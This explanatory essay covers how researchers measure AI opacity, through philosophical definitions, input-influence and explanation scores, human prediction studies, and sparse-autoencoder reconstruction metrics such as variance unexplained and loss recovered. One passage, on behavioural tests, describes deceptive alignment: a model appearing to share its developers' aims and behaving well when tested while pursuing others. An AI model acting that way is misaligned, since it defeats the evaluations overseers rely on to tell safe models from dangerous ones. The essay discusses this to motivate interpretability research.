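# Measuring how opaque an AI system is

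## What opacity is and what a measure of it must specify

An AI system is opaque to a person who does not know the steps by which it turns its inputs into its outputs. For example, a loan-rating program is opaque to a bank clerk who sees that it has rated an applicant as risky but cannot find out how it arrived at the rating. The program may also be opaque to the engineer who built it. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are usually opaque. They get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. People can inspect every number inside a neural network and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

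Researchers have tried to quantify opacity in several ways. Some measures apply to small models that predict, say, whether a borrower will repay. Others estimate how much of a language model's internal activity an explanation leaves out, how long a full explanation would have to be, or how much reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down. Such numbers could help people compare systems, or decide whether to use one where mistakes are serious. But computing them requires several decisions, and two careful people who decide differently can get very different results for the same system.

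### How a neural network computes

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. Numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning anything negative into zero. Training fixes the weights, so they stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, the lists of numbers the network computes along the way, change with every input.

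A hypothetical lender's network has two inputs, an applicant's income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a hidden layer of two units. The applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2. Unit A has weights of 1.5 for income and −2.0 for debt, so it computes 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Unit B has weights of −1.0 and 0.5, so it computes −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, which the rule turns into 0. The activation of the hidden layer is the list (0.5, 0). The output layer multiplies these numbers by 1.2 and −3.0 and adds the results, for a final score of 0.6. A person can follow this calculation by hand and describe in words what each unit does. Unit A raises the score when income is high enough relative to debt, and unit B lowers it when debt is more than twice income.

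A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each token of that reasoning feeds into the computations after it, so people can read some of what leads to the answer, but the rest happens in the activations.

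Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a network's design, learning procedure and data, but do not usually choose the values of its weights. Training sets these values by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors, so the developers end up with a working solution that they did not design.

### Why the weights are not enough

The invented lender's network has six weights, and reading them comes close to understanding it, whereas large language models have tens or hundreds of billions. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard argues that this difference in size matters by itself. The test is to take a model that everybody finds transparent, add one property of neural networks, and see whether it becomes opaque. A small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, counts as transparent, but most readers couldn't follow one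 with millions of rules. Size has the same effect on a program that rates film reviews by weighing positive words against negative ones. "These eight words outweigh these four" is a crude but usable explanation of one verdict, and it stops being usable when there are thousands of words.

By this test, size is enough to make a model's inference opaque, meaning that experts cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is not enough to make the model's training opaque, because even in an enormous decision tree, anyone can work out a single number in it from the training data. Søgaard also tests whether networks are opaque because they work with continuous quantities, and finds that this produces neither kind of opacity.

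Volume is only part of the problem. Zednik points out that many deep networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and that these representations do not map neatly onto single weights. Explaining the network's behaviour requires knowing about the representations, which a printout of the weights does not show. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" with no obvious way of finding turbulence or temperature in it.

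Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers a case in which the number of computations is no obstacle to understanding. An imaginary super-scientist, Susan, knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 1 at a certain step and above 0.8 one step earlier, and she knows the values of all the other variables. She may still not grasp that it rose above 1 *because* it had been above 0.8 while two other variables were above 0.1. Nor can she necessarily work out what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. A measure that only counted the steps she had seen would give her the highest possible score, even though she lacks this understanding.

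### Opaque to whom, and for what reason

Most of the philosophical literature starts from a definition by Humphreys, who was writing about scientific simulations. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system, and it can change as the person learns. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases in which the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Zednik takes "impossible" in a practical sense, as a matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the number of such cases.

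Zednik explains the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". An element can be a step in the process that leads from input to output, or a momentary state of the system. It is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the output. Different people can therefore need different elements. In his example of a bank's risk-scoring system, a teller who enters applications must know that dates of birth go in as year, month, day. The employee who decides on the loan must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and an engineer who has to correct that wants to know which internal variables carry the association. The system could be perfectly transparent to the teller but opaque to the other three.

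People also lack knowledge for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of algorithms at the scale people use them. A lender can end secrecy by publishing its model, and training helps with illiteracy, but neither does much about complexity, which is a problem for experts too. Most technical measures deal only with complexity, because the researchers who run them already have the weights and know how to work with them. A good score on such a measure doesn't help a rejected applicant if the lender keeps the analysis to itself. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity", where the institution could find the reasons and pass them on, but the person affected still does not get them.

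Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, treat Burrell's three reasons as causes of a single form, access opacity, in which people cannot get at the parts of a system that would let them explain, predict and control it. They distinguish this from two other forms:

- Link opacity concerns AI in science. A model may predict a disease from genetic data very accurately and tell a biologist nothing about how the mutations cause it.
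- Semantic opacity concerns meaning. The numbers inside a network are there because they reduce its errors, and they have no standard interpretation as statements about the world.

None of these forms is necessary or sufficient for another, which limits what a single score can cover. For example, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. It might rebuild the activation almost perfectly even though nobody could say what half of the entries stand for. Access would then be good but meaning poor, and neither would establish whether the disease works the way the model's arithmetic suggests.

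### Four choices behind every number

Anyone measuring opacity has to decide which process counts as the whole, what counts as explaining part of it, who the explanation is for, and which inputs the explanation has to cover.

The whole might be one layer's activations, a single pass through the network, or everything a language model does between a question and its answer, including its chain of thought. It might also be the training, which is a separate matter under Søgaard's distinction. Once the whole is fixed, there is still more than one way to divide it. Beisbart turns this into a dilemma for Humphreys. Dividing a computation into a few large steps yields steps that are clearly relevant but also fairly easy to know, so the process hardly looks opaque. Dividing it into single additions yields far too many steps for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The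 choice of division can also change a percentage greatly. If an engineer can explain two of a network's three layers, and the third holds nine tenths of the weights, the engineer has explained 67% of the network counting by layers but 10% counting by weights.

Under a lenient standard, any description that reproduces the system's numbers, or its outputs, counts as an explanation. Under a stricter one, a person must understand the result, which for Beisbart includes being able to say how it would change if the set-up were slightly different, and what change in the set-up would lead to a different result. His example is a climate model that predicts a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the model's equations and starting conditions, so in one sense they know why it gives 0.44. But they would have great difficulty saying what the figure would be under different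 assumptions about clouds without running the model again. The simulation is therefore mostly explained under the lenient standard but very opaque under the strict one.

Beisbart proposes measuring opacity relative to average scientists who have set up the method themselves, know its variables and implementation, and have just applied it for the first time. He leaves open whether they may use a computer to work out the answers, and whether a person together with a machine should count as the one who understands. This matters for AI because the "explanation" is often itself a program. If a program can reproduce a network's behaviour but no human can follow the program, a measure may record success although nobody has learned anything.

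A measure of opacity must also specify the inputs on which an explanation is tested. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2024) uses the example of a simulated pendulum. The exact equation contains the sine of the angle, and solving it for swings of any size takes numerical computation. For small swings, the sine is almost equal to the angle itself, and replacing it with the angle gives an equation that anyone who knows standard mathematics can solve on paper. At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the replacement is off by less than 0.2%, but at 2 radians it is more than twice the true value. A simple explanation based on this approximation would therefore score very well on a test with small swings and very badly on one with large swings.

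A wrong explanation can also fit every test input. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The explanation "it recognises enemy tanks" fits every answer the network gave on those photographs, but a photograph of an enemy tank on a sunny day would show that the explanation is false. Beisbart's rule is to judge a method by its typical applications, which is sensible for an overall figure, but errors on rare inputs can do the most damage.

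### The general formula and its baseline

Many measures of opacity, though not all, compare three scores. The full score is what the system achieves on some test when nobody has altered it. The explained score is what the explanation achieves when it stands in for the system, or for part of it. The baseline is the score with no explanation at all. Then

unexplained share = 1 − (explained score − baseline) / (full score − baseline).

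The denominator is the gap between the baseline and the full score, and the numerator is how much of that gap the explanation closes. An explanation that matches the full score leaves 0% unexplained, and one that scores no better than the baseline leaves 100%.

Suppose the full score is 4.0 and the explained score is 3.2. If the baseline is 0, the explanation covers 3.2 points out of 4.0, or 80%, and 20% is unexplained. If the baseline is 2.0, it covers 1.2 points out of 2.0, or 60%, and 40% is unexplained. The system and the explanation are the same in both cases, and the explanation falls short by 0.8 points, but the analyst divides that shortfall by 4.0 in the first case and by 2.0 in the second. With a baseline of 3.0, the analyst would divide it by 1.0, and 80% would be unexplained.

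The choice of baseline needs a reason. For a test with yes-or-no answers, 50% is the obvious choice because blind guessing gets about half of them right. If a system is right 90% of the time and an explanation of it is right 70% of the time, a baseline of 0 leaves only 22% of the system's performance unexplained, but it credits the explanation for accuracy that guessing would also achieve. With a baseline of 50%, the unexplained share is 50%.

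Inside a network, it is less obvious what "no explanation" should mean. Researchers usually ablate an activation, which means replacing it with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average over many inputs, and measure how far the score falls. Zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so they can damage the output more than the average would. More damage lowers the baseline, which makes every explanation look better.

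The formula also works for errors, where a lower score is better. If a model's error is 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the explanation in place and to 5.0 with nothing in place, the unexplained share is 10%. A share above 100% means that the explanation did worse than the baseline. A negative share means that it did better than the system itself, which is still a mismatch if the aim is to describe what the system does. Even a share of 0% doesn't prove that the explanation describes the system correctly, because an explanation can match a system's accuracy while making its mistakes on different questions.

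A measure that uses more than one input must also specify how to average across them. Suppose the explanation covers 9 of the 10 points between the baseline and the full score on one input, and 0 of 1 on another. The unexplained shares are 10% and 100%, which average to 55%. Adding up the points first gives 2 unexplained out of 11, or 18%. Averaging the shares weights the two inputs equally, while adding up the points first gives more weight to the input with more to explain.

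Some measures are lengths rather than shares. Opaque serial depth, for example, is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without a step that people can read. A length needs no baseline, but the four choices still apply, starting with who must be able to read the step.

### Whether opacity comes in degrees

A serious objection to measuring opacity is that if it depends on who is asking and why, the system itself has no amount of opacity for a percentage to measure. Facchini and Termine criticise computer scientists' common habit of treating neural networks as opaque by nature and decision trees as transparent by nature. Researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than decision trees, because a deep network can show how something built roughly like a brain might carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how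 mutations cause a disease may find both equally useless. On this view, the usual ranking reflects computer scientists' aim of checking how programs work inside.

Humphreys's definition does not obviously allow for degrees either, since a person who misses one relevant element out of a million does not know them all. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, note that Humphreys never says what it is to "know" an algorithm, and they define opacity in terms of justification. Their definition is also all-or-nothing, because an algorithm is opaque to a person who lacks a justification for at least one of its input, its procedure and its output.

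San Pedro replies that the definition leaves room for degrees. One person can know more about a process than another, or more this year than last, and the same person can find one process harder to understand than another. That seems right, but it only gives an ordering. San Pedro leaves open whether anyone can measure the degrees, and whether they could do so objectively. Beisbart worries that if each person's interests decide what is relevant, a simulation stops being opaque to anyone who does not care how it works, which is absurd. He therefore fixes the person and the purpose in advance by defining a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

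Fixing the person and the purpose answers the objection, because "how much is unexplained?" then has an answer that different researchers can check. That answer applies only to that person and that purpose. A regulator looking for discrimination by birthplace might find 15% of a loan system's behaviour unexplained, while an engineer trying to repair the system might find 40% unexplained, without either being mistaken. Similarly, a low figure for one group of people can't stand in for a figure for another. San Pedro raises a related worry that experts' simplifications may make a simulation easier to follow but be opaque themselves, which would move the opacity rather than remove it.

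Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disputes that opacity is always relative to people in this way. The paper objects that accounts in the tradition of Humphreys typically trace opacity to the limitations of the people involved, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different origin. If so, part of the opacity a measure detects may belong to the system, regardless of who is examining it. A researcher would still have to choose a process, a standard of explanation and a set of inputs before computing a measure, and also a baseline for the shares.

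## Scores that do not look inside the model

Some measures need no access to a model's weights or activations. An analyst runs the model on chosen inputs, reads the explanations that come with it, or asks people to guess its outputs. These measures work even when a company keeps its model secret, as long as outsiders can run it. Researchers designed most of them for models that predict something like creditworthiness or heart disease from a short list of inputs.

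A score based only on outputs cannot distinguish two models that behave identically but work differently inside. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, uses the example of a rule that gives a positive decision only to people who are old and have a high income. One program could apply the rule by checking age and then income. Another could produce the same decisions by looking up each person in a table of four stored answers, one for each combination of old or young and high or low income.

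### How much each input matters

Datta and colleagues developed Quantitative Input Influence (QII) to measure how much each input affects a system's decisions. Influence is hard to measure when inputs are correlated. Their main example is a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. If more men than women can lift heavy weights, the software will hire more men whether it relies on gender or on lifting ability.

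Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women can lift the weights. The software hires everyone who can, so it hires 80% of the men and 20% of the women. To find how much an input influences the women's hiring rate, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Record the women's hiring rate on the real data, which is 20%.
2. Replace that input, for every woman, with a value drawn at random from all 100 applicants, and leave her other inputs alone.
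3. Run the software again and subtract the new rate from the old one.

Randomising gender leaves the rate at 20%, so gender has an influence of 0. Randomising lifting ability raises the rate to 50% on average, because half of all applicants can lift the weights. Lifting ability therefore has an influence of −30 percentage points, meaning that the women's real values for this input lower their hiring rate. In symbols, the influence of input *i* is

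ι(*i*) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where Q is the quantity of interest (here, the women's hiring rate), X is the real data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with input *i* randomised.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Under the rule about age and income, a young person with a low income still gets a negative decision if only one of the two inputs changes. When Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census data, they found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence. QII therefore also randomises inputs in groups. If half of the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are unrelated, randomising both inputs gives the young person a 25% chance of a positive decision. If the analyst randomises age first, age adds nothing and income then adds 25 percentage points. In the opposite order, age adds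 the 25 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 12.5 points. This average is called the Shapley value, and game theory uses it to divide a payoff among players. A model with many inputs has too many orders to try, so the analyst averages over a random sample of them.

Datta and colleagues compared QII with ordinary statistics by training models with and without gender as an input. In one model of income, removing gender barely changed the correlation between gender and the model's predictions, from 0.218 to 0.215, while the QII of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. In one model that predicted arrests, removing gender raised the correlation from 0.247 to 0.260. Unlike correlation, QII can show whether a model uses an input. But an influence of 0 for gender doesn't mean that men and women get similar results, because the model can use other inputs that correlate with gender. In one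 income model that did receive gender, marital status had more influence than gender on the gap between men's and women's results.

One weakness of QII is that randomising one input can create people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model's answers about them still count towards the score. The objection about inner workings also applies, because QII gives the same results for the program that checks age and income as for the one that uses a table. That is fine for someone who wants to know whether age affects decisions, but not for an engineer who has to change how the program handles age.

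### How complicated the behaviour is

QII scores each input but not the model as a whole. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) propose three scores for the whole model. They argue that explanations are shorter and more reliable when a model uses few inputs, does not combine them in complicated ways, and responds simply to each one.

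The first score is the number of inputs the model uses. The analyst changes one input at a time in a sample of cases and counts it as used if any prediction changes. In a test on decision trees that predicted house prices, the count was wrong by 0.28 inputs on average with 10 sampled cases, and exactly right with 500. A sample of 500 could still miss an input that matters only in very rare cases.

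The second score, interaction strength, measures how much the effect of one input depends on the others. The analyst builds a simplified model that adds up the average effect of each input, and divides its squared error in reproducing the original model's predictions by the variance of those predictions. This is the general formula for the unexplained share, with the average prediction as the baseline.

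In the population described above, the rule about age and income gives 25% of people a positive decision. Being old and having a high income each raise the chance of a positive decision by 50 percentage points on average. Adding up these effects gives predictions of −0.25 for people who are neither old nor rich, 0.25 for people who are one or the other, and 0.75 for people who are both. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the interaction strength is 0.33. Treating age and income separately leaves a third of the variation in the decisions unexplained.

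The third score, main effect complexity, is roughly the number of straight lines needed to draw the effect of each input, averaged over the inputs. Molnar and colleagues used all three scores to compare models that rated white wines from 0 to 10 based on 11 chemical properties. The most accurate model had an average error of 0.41, an interaction strength of 0.64 and a main effect complexity of 4.2. The best model with only straight-line effects had no interactions, but its average error was 0.58. Someone choosing between the two can see how much accuracy they would lose by using the simpler model.

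Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore the structure of the model. On data about superconductors, a decision tree only two levels deep had an interaction strength of 0.22 and a random forest, which combines many trees, had 0.25, even though a person can read the small tree in seconds but could not follow the forest. The other scores separate the two models, since the tree uses 3 inputs and the forest uses 81, but they still describe only behaviour. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) distinguishes the complexity of a model from that of the function it computes, and notes that the first only sets an upper limit on the second. A huge network can therefore get excellent scores because it computes a very simple function, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

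Researchers at the AI governance company Holistic AI propose several scores. Some measure whether a model relies on a few inputs or many, and how stable this pattern is across the model. They use entropy, a standard measure of spread, which is 0 if one input has all the importance and about 1.58 bits if three inputs share it equally. Another score measures how sharply the model's average prediction bends as one input changes, so a straight line counts as simplest. Another measures how well a simple substitute model imitates the original.

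A model that relies almost entirely on one input but responds to it very irregularly can score well on concentration but poorly on simplicity. The scores also do not show how the model works. A small decision tree that imitates a network perfectly is a good summary of what the network does, but the network may compute its outputs differently.

### How many questions an explanation answers

The Degree of eXplainability (DoX) scores the text that explains a system. In *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) base it on the idea that explaining something means answering many questions about it, including why, how, what for and what if. The analyst lists the aspects that need explaining. Software splits the text into small pieces, and a language model rates from 0 to 1 how relevant each piece is to each question about each aspect. The software drops ratings below a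 threshold, adds up the rest, and averages the totals over all aspects and questions.

For example, suppose the aspects of a loan decision are income and debt, and the threshold is 0.4. For the question "why", two pieces of text about income score 0.6 and 0.5, and one about debt scores 0.3. The total for income is 1.1, and the total for debt is 0 because 0.3 is below the threshold. The score for "why" is the average of the two totals, 0.55. The software does the same for the other questions and averages the results.

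Sovrano and Vitali give an example about heart disease with six aspects, including angina, stroke and symptoms. A sentence stating that angina happens when part of the heart gets too little oxygen scores 0.29 overall, with 0.57 for "why" and "how" but 0 for "who" and "when". A sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0 for everything.

DoX was also tested on explanations from AI systems for healthcare and finance, including in two user studies with more than 190 participants in total. Explanations with higher DoX scores tended to be more usable, as measured objectively by how well people did with them. This supports using DoX to rank explanations of the same thing, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.5 means the same for a medical system as for a credit system.

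DoX does not check whether the text is true, and Sovrano and Vitali recommend using it alongside measures of correctness. A sentence that blamed angina on too much oxygen would probably score about as well as the correct one. Because the software adds up the ratings, extra relevant text can raise the score but never lower it, even if the explanation becomes too long to read. The objection about inner workings is especially strong here, since a company could raise its DoX score by rewriting the documentation without changing the model, and two different models with the same documentation would get the same score.

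### Whether people can predict the model

A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, participants see an input and guess the output. The score is their accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one. If they are right 60% of the time without it and 75% with it, the score is 15 percentage points. The subtraction matters because people can often guess the output from common sense.

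A fair test also has to rule out other reasons for a gain. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 participants on image models. One group saw no explanations and another saw uninformative ones, in case seeing any explanation made people pay more attention. Participants saw explanations only while learning about the model, because an explanation shown during the test might give away the answer.

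Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on small neural networks that used six inputs to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Participants got an explanation in the form of a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply the inputs by, or a mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's answer 40 times, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes without, and saw the answer after each prediction. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The decision tree raised accuracy from 63.9% to 78.7% for mushrooms and from 63.9% to 74.8% for wine, while the weights made no significant difference.

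The measured gain from the weights probably understates how much they helped. For wine, people who had learned from weights scored 72.3% with the weights hidden, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from the tree. The first group seems to have remembered the weights, which raised its baseline. No group went through the whole experiment without explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind of explanation helped in total. The results also apply only to people who could follow the instructions, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 who failed a comprehension check.

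Participants then had to change one input so that the network would give a different answer. This task is closer to Beisbart's stricter standard of understanding, and it was much harder. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from the tree. An explanation can therefore help people do well on forward simulation and still leave them unable to say what would change the result.

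People can also predict a model correctly for the wrong reasons. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wiggly curves. The AI's answer depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a highlighted area showed people where to look. Average accuracy was 69% when the highlighting was fully correct and 52.5% when only 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Some of the others may have understood it and struggled to put it into words, but 9 described a different pattern.

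People's confidence in their predictions is an even worse guide. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to altered versions of a question it had already answered. Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

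Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a second AI model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth found that this can give very different results from testing people. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, although these averages covered more models and questions than the human test. On questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that a language model can also bypass the explanation and predict the answer in some other way. A gain measured with an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that people would understand the system better.

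### When behaviour is enough

Scores based on behaviour are enough when the question is about behaviour and the tests cover the inputs the model will receive. If two models give the same output for every input, no loan applicant is better off with one than with the other. A lender can use behavioural scores to check whether a model with six inputs treats otherwise identical men and women differently. Forward simulation is a good test of whether staff can anticipate the model's decisions, even if they don't know how it computes them.

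Analysts can usually test only a sample of inputs. Suppose a lender's model approves every application whose reference number ends in one particular six-digit sequence. If the endings are random, a test of 10,000 applications has about a 99% chance of missing this flaw, in which case the model will look the same as one without it. The problem is much worse for language models, which accept almost any text.

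A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In that case, a safe model and a dangerous one would both be expected to behave well in tests, so telling them apart may require evidence from the activations.

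## The share of a model's internal activity left unexplained

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations and check how much of them an explanation accounts for. In a large language model, a single activation can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers start by rewriting it as a combination of simpler parts that they hope people can understand. They can then measure how much of the activation the combination fails to reproduce.

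### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its dictionary consists of features, each of which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the names of cities. The SAE processes an activation in three steps:

1. It computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary.
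2. It sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 largest.
3. It multiplies each feature by its strength and adds up the results. The total is the reconstruction.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write these steps as two equations, which in slightly simpler notation are

h = σ(W₁(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W₂h + b.

Here x is the activation, h is the list of strengths, σ is the rule that sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W₂ are the features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. Some designs also add a penalty for using many features at once.

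Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3.4, 3.7), and the dictionary has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b and c are zero, and that the SAE computes a feature's strength by multiplying the feature with the activation, number by number, and adding the results. A's strength is then 3.4, B's is 3.7, and C's is 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0. If the SAE keeps only the strongest feature, the reconstruction is 5.0 × C = (3.0, 4.0). It is off by 0.4 and −0.3, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Using A and B together would give no error but take two features instead of one.

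Real dictionaries are much larger than the activations they describe. One that Engels and colleagues studied has about 16,000 features for activations of fewer than 5,000 numbers, and uses about 60 of those features to describe each activation. A person can look through 60 features, and if each one means something, the list roughly describes what the model is representing at that point.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that an SAE's features can compress activations more efficiently than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The paper adds that people may still be unable to understand those features.

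### The fraction of variance unexplained

The simplest score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation and ‖…‖² means squaring the numbers in a list and adding them up. This is the general formula for the unexplained share, applied to errors. The baseline is the error from guessing the average activation every time, and a perfect reconstruction has an error of 0. If the average squared error is 0.25 and the total variance is 2.5, the FVU is 10%.

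FVU weights all variance in the activations equally, but some of it may affect the model's output more than the rest. Suppose that 1% of the variance encodes whether a sentence contains the word "not", and another 20% has no effect on later layers. An SAE that misses only the 20% has an FVU of 20% and leaves the model's answers unchanged, while one that misses only the 1% has an FVU of 1% but may cause the model to give the opposite of its normal answer when it runs on the reconstruction.

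Evidence from real models also shows that an error's direction matters as well as its size. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE reconstructions damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. Two later studies replaced the random changes with steps from one real activation towards another, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that models mostly ignore changes in arbitrary directions but respond to changes like those that different inputs produce. SAE errors seem to resemble the changes that models respond to, so it would be a mistake to treat them as harmless noise.

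A low FVU also doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. The formula needs only a reconstruction, however it was produced, so it also applies to methods that rebuild an activation from a written description, such as those in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

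### Loss recovered

A second score measures how the errors affect the model's predictions. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activations at one point with their reconstructions, runs the later layers on them, and records the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and 2.2 to about 11%.

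The researcher also needs a baseline, which is the loss after ablating the activations. The score is then

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with reconstruction) / (ablated loss − original loss).

Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction recovers 9.8 of the 10.0 points, or 98%. If the researcher instead replaces the activations with their average, the loss might rise only to 6.0. The same reconstruction then recovers 3.8 of 4.0 points, or 95%, so the unexplained share rises from 2% to 5%.

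An ablated loss of 12.0 is a very low baseline. A program that gave the same probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5. Setting the activations to zero in this example makes the model worse than uniform guessing, so even a poor reconstruction would recover most of the loss. Two papers that both report 98% may therefore describe SAEs of very different quality, and readers can't tell unless the papers also give the three losses.

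### The compute-equivalent measure

A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 can matter, because a few tenths of a point can separate a strong language model from a much weaker one. The compute-equivalent measure avoids the ablated baseline by comparing the damaged model with smaller ones. It is the compute needed to train a model whose ordinary loss matches the original model's loss with the reconstruction in place, as a percentage of the compute used to train the original. If a model trained with a fifth of the compute has a loss of 2.2, the SAE scores 20% on this measure, compared with 98% and 95% on the other two.

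In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this measure to GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on its activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

The compute-equivalent figure does not mean that 90% of GPT-4 was unexplained, because loss falls slowly as compute grows and developers spend most of the compute on the last small improvements. Those improvements account for much of the difference between a leading model and its predecessors, but they look negligible when measured by loss recovered. The compute-equivalent figure is therefore more informative about whether an SAE captures a model's most advanced abilities.

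The measure is hard for outsiders to use because it requires a series of smaller models trained in a similar way, which they rarely have. The score also depends on how those smaller models are trained. If developers learn to reach a loss of 2.2 with half as much compute and use the new method for the comparison, the score of an older model's SAE halves even though the SAE hasn't changed.

Later studies of open-weight models often report other quantities, such as the plain percentage increase in loss, which would be 10% for the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 in the example. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations of individual units in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and its loss rose by 2.9%. A plain percentage can be calculated without an ablated baseline, but it doesn't show how much ability the model has lost.

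### The part that dictionaries keep missing

Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but even a very large one may still leave a substantial share. When Gao and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against the number of features, the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. On such a curve, the FVU might fall from 30% to 20%, then 15%, then 12.5% with each tenfold increase in dictionary size, approaching 10% without reaching it.

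Engels and colleagues directly studied the unexplained remainder, which they call "dark matter". Interpretability researchers were already using this comparison with astronomy. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The study used 329 existing SAEs for three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That gave them about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the other 97,000 to test them.

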